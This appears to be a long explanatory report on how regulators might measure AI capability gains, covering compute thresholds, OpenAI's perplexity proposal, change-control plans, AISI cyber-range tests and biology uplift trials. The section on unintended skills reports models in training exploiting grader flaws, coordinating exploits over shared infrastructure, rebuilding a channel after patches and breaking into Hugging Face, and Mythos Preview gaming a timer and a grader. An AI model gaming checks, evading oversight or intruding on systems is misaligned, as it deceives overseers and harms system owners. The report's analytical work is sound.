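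Anthropic's safety policy once relied on a related quantity, effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. The first version, from 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase. In 2024 Anthropic kept that trigger and added a second, which could catch gains the first might miss. It called for a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now relies on periodic Risk Reports instead of a fixed multiple of compute.

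### What can a regulator know before the work starts?

Williams and colleagues looked for triggers that would single out the riskiest downstream developers (people who modify a model somebody else built). They list fifteen candidates with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Some, such as the developer's size, are easy to measure but have little to do with risk. The following seven concern the modification or its result.

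| Possible trigger | Measurable before the work is done? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the modification | Roughly | Misses cheap changes, such as light fine-tuning that removes safeguards |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Yes | Misses the same cheap changes and everything other than fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Hard to separate such data from ordinary biology |
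| Type of modification | Yes | Ignores its extent, and new techniques can escape the list |
| Improvement in capability | No | Somebody has to test the modified model |
| Higher inference cost | No | Relevant to only some modifications |
| Compute-equivalent gain | No | Difficult to measure and to interpret |

Most of what a regulator can know before a model is modified predicts risk poorly, and better evidence becomes available only once the modified model exists. By then a company may already be using it, and if the company has published the weights, nobody can take them back.

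Williams and colleagues suggest combining a specific trigger with a general one. The specific trigger would be a compute threshold, which could start very high, for instance at 10% of the threshold that brings an original developer under regulation. The general trigger would cover any modification that may have created an unacceptable risk. With the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, 10% would be 10²⁴. That is ten times lower than one third of the compute in the worked example, but the modification that used 10²³ operations would still fall below it. Only the general trigger could cover that modification, and it relies on the modifier's own judgement.

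Even counting operations involves choices. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. It need not count failed experiments, safety tests, or the training of the parent model in distillation. Suppose a company trains a parent with 3×10²⁶ operations and a student with 5×10²⁴. The student's total will normally stay below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, even if the student has gained much of the parent's skill. Estimates can also be off by 30%, so a reported 9×10²⁴ could really be 1.17×10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

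Williams and colleagues also worry that developers can game any threshold by stopping just short of it. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, the model receives 90% more training compute without any of them crossing a one-third threshold.

### Scores, costs and trials with people

A regulator could avoid the problems of using compute as a trigger by testing the model instead. Equal rises in a benchmark score can have very unequal effects, though, which is a problem for the obvious trigger, a rise of a set number of points. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time, so a five-point rise on a test of single steps triples the success rate on the whole task. A 20-point rise, from 20% to 40% per step, still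 leaves the model failing almost every time.

Benchmarks also wear out. Pachocki considers that existing ones had largely saturated by the time GPT-4 arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Once every new model scores near 100%, the test can't register a further improvement. And a company that tested its old model lazily and its new one thoroughly will report a gain that partly reflects better testing. (The reverse is more worrying, because weak testing of the new model can hide a real gain.)

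Tracking inference cost can help detect one kind of improvement that tracking training compute misses. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success, with no change to its parameters. Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, which a regulator could in principle notice. But higher spending may also reflect waste, and prices fall when chips improve. Distillation may even make a skill more dangerous by lowering its cost so that more people can afford to use it, and a trigger based only on rising costs would not detect this.

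Measured uplift comes closest to showing what matters, which is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it. But reliably detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 200 people with the model and 200 without. The biology trial had only 153 participants, and its models were out of date by the time the results were available. Researchers also cannot ethically ask people to make the real weapon, so they have to use a harmless task that resembles it, and the result holds only for people like the participants. Uplift trials are therefore better for occasionally checking a cheaper measure than for deciding whether next month's update needs a new assessment.

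### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that is available much earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He regards modern AI mostly as a way of using what a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of data. If he is right, better prediction should be the earliest sign that a model will gain new skills.

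Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. To measure log-perplexity, a researcher takes text that the model has not seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero, but real text is never fully predictable.

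OpenAI published figures for text from its own internal code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared at each level. The third and fourth columns below convert the scores, assuming, as is usual, that the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
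|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Expected soon | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in these numbers represent large changes in ability, so a regulator using this scale would have to distinguish reliably between, say, 0.80 and 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear in the range covered by the last row, but he doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also admits that nobody could easily have foreseen the earlier ones. A company could therefore use perplexity to decide when to look harder for new abilities, but not to work out which ones to look for.

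The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he named no first limit or date. No other developer is known to have accepted the idea.

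Perplexity has an advantage over raw compute as a metric. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the compute count falls by 90% but the perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate metric and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute for this reason.

Perplexity's main weakness, as Pachocki concedes, is that it misses gains from longer reasoning. If the modification in the worked example taught the model to reason for longer, the compute-equivalent gain could be 10 while perplexity might not change at all. Perplexity would also miss gains from tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. OpenAI therefore recommends using it "alongside other evaluations", which would have to detect most of the gains from post-training.

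Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Microsoft's AI chief objected, according to PYMNTS, that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that the score is the average log-loss per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same probability to a document, with a total log-loss of 800, the model that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the model that divides it into 800 larger tokens scores 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common text that no model had seen in training, and OpenAI can hardly share its private code. A model trained on more code than its rivals might also predict code better without being more capable in general.

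### Compared with what?

Each of these measures needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of measure. SB 53 sets a baseline in one of its exceptions, which excludes a risk if it comes from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a model's answer by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it.

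That baseline is nearly fixed, since it ignores progress in AI. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 works similarly. If a rival has already published open weights with a certain hacking skill, and a careful company then builds a closed model with the same skill, the comparison with 2021 treats the closed model as a large added danger that requires expensive safeguards. But attackers can download the rival's model, so the safeguards may drive customers away and protect hardly anyone. A fixed baseline can therefore put the heaviest burden on the company that contributed least to the problem.

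Comparing each model with the best one already available creates a worse problem than the one it seems to solve, because a large improvement made in small steps may never trigger an assessment. Suppose a new assessment is due whenever a model is 25% more capable than its predecessor, on whatever scale the regulator uses. A company could release five successive models, each 20% better than the last, without triggering an assessment. The fifth would be about 2.5 times as capable as the model the company started from (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49), and a tenth would be about 6.2 times as capable.

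Competitors can also use each other as an excuse. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its own model made no difference because the other was available anyway. But stopping both releases could have prevented the danger. When the models are closed, the excuse is also weaker than it looks, because the rival might withdraw its model or repair its safeguards next month.

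The European definition of "high-impact capabilities" covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission explicitly doesn't treat this as a fixed level. As the leading models improve, a model whose abilities stay the same can stop qualifying, even though it is just as useful to an attacker as before. The rules limit this effect by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies unless its developer proves otherwise.

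Comparing each new model with the last one that received a full assessment, rather than with the most recent model, removes much of the drift. In the example of 20% steps, the second release would be 44% above the assessed model and trigger a new assessment. The Code of Practice uses a similar comparison, letting signatories do less testing on a model that is no more capable or risky than a reference model whose risks they have already judged acceptable. This change of baseline doesn't help the careful company with the reckless rival. For that case, a regulator could keep the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous the world has become, and use the moving one only to decide how much of the burden each company should carry.

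### Approving changes in advance

All the triggers so far apply to each change separately, which is hard to manage when a company updates its models every few weeks. Regulators of other products sort changes by risk instead. Williams and colleagues report that drug makers in the EU and Britain can make minor changes to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but need approval before making major ones. Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft in the United States or the EU needs a supplementary certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft.

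The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further by letting manufacturers of medical devices, including those that contain AI, submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, software that reads scans could learn from images taken by additional scanners, provided it still meets the accuracy targets the manufacturer set beforehand.

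A plan for a language model might allow monthly fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, up to a stated amount of compute, with a standard set of hacking and biology tests after each round. A score above an agreed ceiling would trigger a full assessment. If the ceiling is set relative to the version the regulator approved, many small updates cannot add up to a large unexamined one. The company also benefits because it knows in advance which updates it can release without waiting.

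Advance approval suits changes whose effects people can foresee. People can judge changes to a medical device against its one intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and Pachocki's admission about the next range of perplexity suggests that its own developers can't list what a major upgrade will bring. The method would therefore fit routine updates and product-specific fine-tuning much better than a new round of large-scale reinforcement learning. It also requires someone with the authority to approve the plan, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state agency that authority.

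## Does general training produce dangerous skills that nobody aimed at?

Advance approval works only for skills that a developer expects, so it matters how often training produces skills that nobody planned. Companies mostly train their models to program, reason and follow instructions better. This training has also made models more dangerous in cybersecurity. It has given them a great deal of expert knowledge in biology, but there is much less evidence that this knowledge helps people finish the laboratory work.

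### How harmless tasks teach dangerous skills

Dangerous tasks are made up mostly of ordinary steps. To break into a network, an attacker reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it might fail, tries something, reads the error message and tries again, while keeping track of a plan. A programmer who fixes other people's software does much the same things.

Pre-training supplies the knowledge behind dangerous skills. If the training text contains a faulty program and later the corrected version, a model has to represent somehow what was wrong with the original to predict the correction well. An attacker needs to know the same thing. The public internet also holds security textbooks and laboratory manuals, and a model learns from those unless the developer filters them out.

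Reinforcement learning adds persistence and the habit of correcting mistakes. In a typical harmless task, the model receives a program that fails a test and earns a reward if it makes the test pass. Over many attempts, training strengthens whatever behaviour tended to work, such as running the program early or checking a guess before building on it. These habits help whatever the purpose of the task, so they are just as useful to someone who wants to steal data from the program's owner.

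| General skill | Harmless task that trains it | Dangerous task that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading large code bases | Adding a feature to old software | Finding a flaw to exploit |
| Planning over many steps | Moving a company's records to a new system | Moving through a company's network |
| Correcting errors | Debugging | Reworking an attack that failed |
| Recalling and combining literature | Reviewing research for a new drug | Planning work with a known pathogen |

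Reinforcement learning can also directly reward models for hacking, though nobody intends it. The software that scores a task has flaws, and a model that exploits them gets the reward without doing the work. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, this began at OpenAI weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Models in training had mistakenly been given some impossible tasks. They used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to carry out a cyber operation. OpenAI noticed when the activity caused an outage. It patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel.

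Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes milder cases from testing. Asked to make a training program run faster, the model moved the computation into a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecast on them. Anthropic caught both tricks and threw out the scores. A large part of hacking is finding gaps between what a system checks and what its builders meant it to check, and a training process that fails to catch such tricks gives the model practice at finding such gaps.

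Skills are easier to control when developers train for them deliberately. The researchers who fine-tuned genome models to design bacteriophages knew which skill they wanted, which data they had used to get it, and what to test for afterwards. They could also have cancelled the project without giving up anything else. But when dangerous skills are a side effect of making a programming assistant better, the company would have to stop improving the assistant to avoid them.

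### Did Anthropic train Mythos Preview to hack?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, mainly because of its cyber skills. It gave selected companies access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced that programme, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

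Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means carrying out long tasks with tools. Anthropic reasons in *Claude Project Glasswing* that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find and fix the software's flaws. The company's red team, which looks for dangerous uses of its models, wrote at the time that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities.

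Some retellings broaden that claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's wording would still be accurate if the training had included security exercises among thousands of other programming tasks, as long as nobody was aiming for a model that could break into browsers. The system card describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, so outsiders can't check how much security material it contained. A company also has an interest in presenting a dangerous skill as a by-product.

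Other companies' models provide a better test. If hacking skill comes with general programming ability, rivals should reach it soon after they reach the same general level. Anthropic's red-team head, Logan Graham, expected similar models from other companies within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By May, sooner than he expected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had equalled the first published result for Mythos Preview on a long simulated attack. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for giving security professionals fuller access to cyber skills. The programme covered Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as a newer Mythos. The by-product account predicts this spread, but the same spread would appear if every company had quietly added security training.

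### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The most detailed independent tests come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Real attacks link many such exploits together, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines.

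One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and testers count how many steps it completes. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

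A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models could easily differ by three. Results from a second range, Cooling Tower, make it more likely that the improvement is real. This range imitates a site with industrial control equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, but the newer one became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

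The two versions had the same name and came from the same company, and people could tell them apart only by testing them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April. AISI's first published figures therefore understated the capabilities of the model already in use. AISI concludes that large gains don't always come with a new release. A rule that requires testing only at release could miss such gains.

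### The doubling time keeps changing

AISI tracks progress over years with a measure called a time horizon. Testers estimate how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then work out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Someone who used the November figure to plan for the following April would have expected horizons to lengthen by about half, while the February figure implied that they would double. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

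The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust to the loss of any single model, since leaving one out moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0. Its weaknesses are in the tasks. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can't measure how much further its ability extends. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. The limit keeps the models comparable, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could get from them, because more computing at the time of use is one of the cheapest ways to improve a finished model. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

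### What ranges without defenders can't show

AISI's ranges have no security team watching the network and little of the software that companies use to detect intruders. The tests also don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The tests don't show whether it could successfully attack a well-defended network.

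Detection could greatly reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a model never fails at any of the 32 steps, but at each step there is a 2% chance that a defender notices and shuts the attack down. The model then finishes about 52% of the time. It finishes about 19% of the time if the chance is 5% per step, and about 3% if it is 10%. A model may also take hundreds of actions to complete one step, and many of them would look suspicious on a monitored network. The ranges don't show how easy a successful attempt would be to detect, whether a model could learn to be harder to detect, or how often it would get into a network without being given access.

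Three other kinds of evidence partly fill the gap. The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models got into the company's working systems without its consent. We can't estimate a success rate from one incident, but it shows that the models can use the skill outside simulations.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Critical rating for Astra, one of its general-purpose models. If the rating is right, Astra can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems, an ability that AISI's ranges could not establish for Mythos Preview. OpenAI made this assessment itself. It acted on the rating by restricting access to the model's full cyber skills, which is some evidence for the rating, since a company gains little from restricting its product for no reason. Still, sceptics had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, and the same suspicion applies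 to OpenAI's rating.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked into that accusation. It separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. The evidence for a jump is strong on exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried in its internal tests by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview often developed exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

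The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. It is unclear how much of this rise came from a better model, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and so many people searching at once would have found more flaws with an older model too. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that others had already scanned with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than its predecessors. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

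AISI plans to add active defenders and intrusion detection to its ranges. It has also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own working cloud systems so that its engineers could correct them (AISI, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*).

### Biology: from knowledge to laboratory work

Biology is a harder test of whether benchmark gains become practical ability, because the decisive work doesn't happen on a computer. Models passed experts on written questions some time ago. People with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% on a set of biology questions, and AISI reports that frontier models now score far above that. On a virology test with images, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview scored 0.57, compared with 0.48 for Opus 4.6 and 0.22 for human experts.

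*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers preregistered their plan and randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Independent judges decided who had succeeded. Previous studies of hands-on work had included at most ten people. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

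If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed the tasks with AI and five completed them without it. A rough 95% interval from those numbers runs from AI cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of that time didn't have a huge effect, such as a tenfold increase, but a doubling is still quite possible. Detecting a doubling from such a low starting rate would have required roughly 320 people in each group.

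Hong and colleagues point out that question-and-answer tests miss part of what a novice has to do. A benchmark grades a model's reply to a well-written question, but a novice has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and then carry out the right one by hand over weeks.

Anthropic's findings from April 2026 concern people with more training. The company distinguishes two dangers. One is significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical education. The other is help for expert-backed teams seeking new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. In the trials with people, testers used a version of the model without its safeguards. They also set the level that would count as a warning for each test.

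| Test of Mythos Preview | Result | Level that would count as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen experts rate its help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2, and nobody gave a 4 | Median of 2 for known weapons; a 4 from at least a third of experts for new ones |
| Biologists with doctorates write a protocol for recovering a known virus | 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, on average | Fewer than 1.8 |
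| Ten such biologists draft a catastrophic scenario | No plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work | One such plan |
| The model designs biological sequences for a set purpose | Better than three quarters of 57 human specialists, but not the best of them | Better than three quarters, then better than the best |

In the protocol test, the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, and Anthropic reports that both the newer model and its users did better than people with only the internet. But any one of the 18 critical errors would ruin the procedure, so a typical protocol from the Mythos group would still have failed. The groups were very small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. A group using the older Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because it had four days instead of three.

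The experts found that the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. They also found that it helped people most in subjects they knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field. Common complaints were that the model made needlessly complicated plans, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and tended to elaborate on bad ideas without challenging them.

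Anthropic found it hard to be confident about whether the model had reached the capability level for known weapons, and applied its strong safeguards as if it had. It concluded that the model had not reached the level for new weapons, because the model's scientific judgement was weak. These findings compare the model with the tools of 2023, so they reflect several years of progress in AI rather than the effect of one more model.

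The complaints fit CSIS's explanation for why cyber skill is ahead, which is that a computer can check code. A bad laboratory plan fails weeks later, in a lab with no connection to the training process. If CSIS is right, the side effect should be strongest wherever a computer can check the result. Sequence design fits this pattern. The specialists' task included data and a numerical score, and it is the biological test on which Mythos Preview came closest to the best humans.

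### How closely do dangerous skills follow general ability?

If dangerous skills always rose in step with general ability, developers could estimate them by measuring general ability alone. Cyber skill comes fairly close to following this pattern. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, using a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

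Anthropic used a similar method for general ability, with hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models, and also found a jump. Its best models had been improving at a steady rate, but in the period leading to Mythos Preview that rate rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on when one takes the speed-up to have begun. General ability and cyber skill therefore rose unusually fast in the same model, as the by-product account predicts. But the two indices use different scales, so we can't tell from them whether cyber skill rose more than the gain in general ability would explain. Any excess might suggest training aimed at security.

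Cyber skills and general software skills are also improving at a similar pace. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. "General ability" may be too broad a description of what drives this progress. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, points out that the model improved a lot over its predecessor on tests of programming and of exploiting flaws, but little on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The science scores may have had little room left to rise. If that isn't the reason, cyber skill follows the ability to do long, practical software work more closely than it follows knowledge.

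Some dangerous skills don't improve as general ability rises. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and one of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model could get around that screening. Mythos Preview did worse on this test than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, although Mythos Preview is the most capable of the three by almost every other measure. A rise in general ability is still a good reason to test for dangerous skills, but general scores can't replace those tests.

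### Could a developer foresee a jump before training?

A developer can foresee that a planned model will be better than the last one, and to some extent by how much. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that nobody should have been surprised that Mythos Preview was above the trend. It is larger than Opus or Sonnet, so it gained from its size as well as from the usual progress over time. Anthropic knew the model's size before training began.

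Predicting which dangerous tasks the new model will be able to complete is much harder, partly because a long task can fail at any step. If all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack were equally difficult and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 87% of the time would complete about one attempt in a hundred, and a tester who made ten attempts would probably see only failures. At 96% per step, the model would complete about 3 attempts in 10, and at 98%, about 5 in 10. A smooth improvement in single steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in complete attacks. In reality, a few steps are much harder than the rest, so progress can depend on one obstacle that nobody has identified.

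Counting the steps a model completes in an attack gives earlier warning than counting finished attacks. Opus 4.6 had already reached the halfway point on average when no model had yet finished. CyScenarioBench records only complete operations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0% on it, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. A company can't judge from a score of zero how close its next model is to succeeding.

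Forecasts also need tests that current models can't pass. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its general index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the estimate of its ability less certain. Mythos Preview also solves nearly all of Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used to estimate losses from ransomware, so Cybench no longer helps measure the most capable models.

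Anthropic's account suggests that the useful warnings come during training. Its staff saw early signs that the model was likely to have very strong general capabilities. They were worried enough that, for the first time, they held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use of an early version on 24 February 2026. They checked for behaviour that might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic describes the leap in cyber skill as something it found by testing the model, not something it had forecast.

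For biology, Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of the model taken during training and reported the highest score. This makes it less likely to miss a skill that appears in one snapshot and fades in the next. But Anthropic admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

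## How much can be added to a model after it is trained?

Even a flawless test of Mythos Preview would have measured only what it could do with the tools, instructions and computing time that Anthropic gave it. Someone else may later give it better tools and instructions, or more computing time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such improvements post-training enhancements. As mentioned earlier, their review of published examples found that most enhancements improve a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. When enhancements needed extra training, it usually took less than 1% of the original training compute.

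### Five kinds of enhancement

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Researchers at Google, for instance, fine-tuned PaLM models on scientific papers, keeping the mathematical notation that ordinary data cleaning strips out. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat the original 540-billion-parameter model on two hard tests of mathematics and science. This fine-tuning used about 10% as much computing as the original training, an unusually large share for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. A fine-tuning run at 1% of that would cost $500,000, and the cheapest kind, at 0.01%, would cost $5,000. Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer offers the service, but anyone with the hardware can fine-tune one with open weights.

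Tools let a model act on the world outside its text. The model writes a search query or some code, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model. One research team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out chemical syntheses. Teaching an early model to browse the web took about 0.01% of the compute used to train it originally. Today's leading models are already trained to use tools, so a customer only has to connect the tools.

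Scaffolds can organise longer work by dividing a job into parts, storing notes and showing the model the errors in its code. A scaffold called LATS has the model try several next steps, judge which looks most promising, and go back if it fails. With LATS, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test, though it used about 80 times as much inference compute (the computing power a model spends while working). Any programmer with paid access to a model can build a scaffold.

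A user can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. With a million attempts at each problem, a small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming model, outperformed a version that had taken about 100 times as much computing to train but made only a thousand attempts. The user needs a way to recognise a good result, such as running a program against tests, having a second model rate the answers, or picking the most common answer. None of these works well for a laboratory plan whose flaws take weeks to show.

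The simplest enhancement is to let the model work for longer, which anyone willing to pay can do. The extra time can go to one long attempt, which lets the model build on what it has discovered, or to several short ones, which let it start over when an attempt begins badly.

The survey's estimates for some typical enhancements show how cheap they are to set up:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
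|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on well-cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Same |
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on factual questions | 0.01% | Same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| The LATS scaffold | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| A second model choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |

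At these prices, many people can increase a model's dangerous capabilities, some of them without meaning to. Williams and colleagues point out that a company improving a model for a legitimate purpose can also make it more useful for causing harm, and may not know enough about the original model to notice.

### Converting a score into training compute

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they worked out compute-equivalent gains from other people's results, usually in one of two ways.

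Where they could, the researchers looked for a small enhanced model that beat a large ordinary one. In one study, a model with 6 billion parameters submitted whichever of its 100 answers a second model rated highest. It did better on mathematical word problems than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The enhancement was therefore worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute, an estimate that requires no assumption about how scores rise with compute.

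Otherwise they assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In another mathematics study, a model trained with 200 times as much computing scored 20 points higher. An enhancement that added 8 points was therefore worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the original compute. This method can give absurd results. For the fine-tuned PaLM models, the direct comparison on one mathematics test showed a gain of at least 67, while the assumed trend gave 1,700. When the researchers also let the model vote among many answers, the trend gave 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausible. Researchers also tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their method does best, which pushes the estimates up further.

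The survey's figures date from the period of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer, came a year later. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much this training had added. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of ordinary OpenAI models and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three science and mathematics tests, and with Anthropic's models included, the central estimate was about 10 times, but individual results ranged from 1 to 100.

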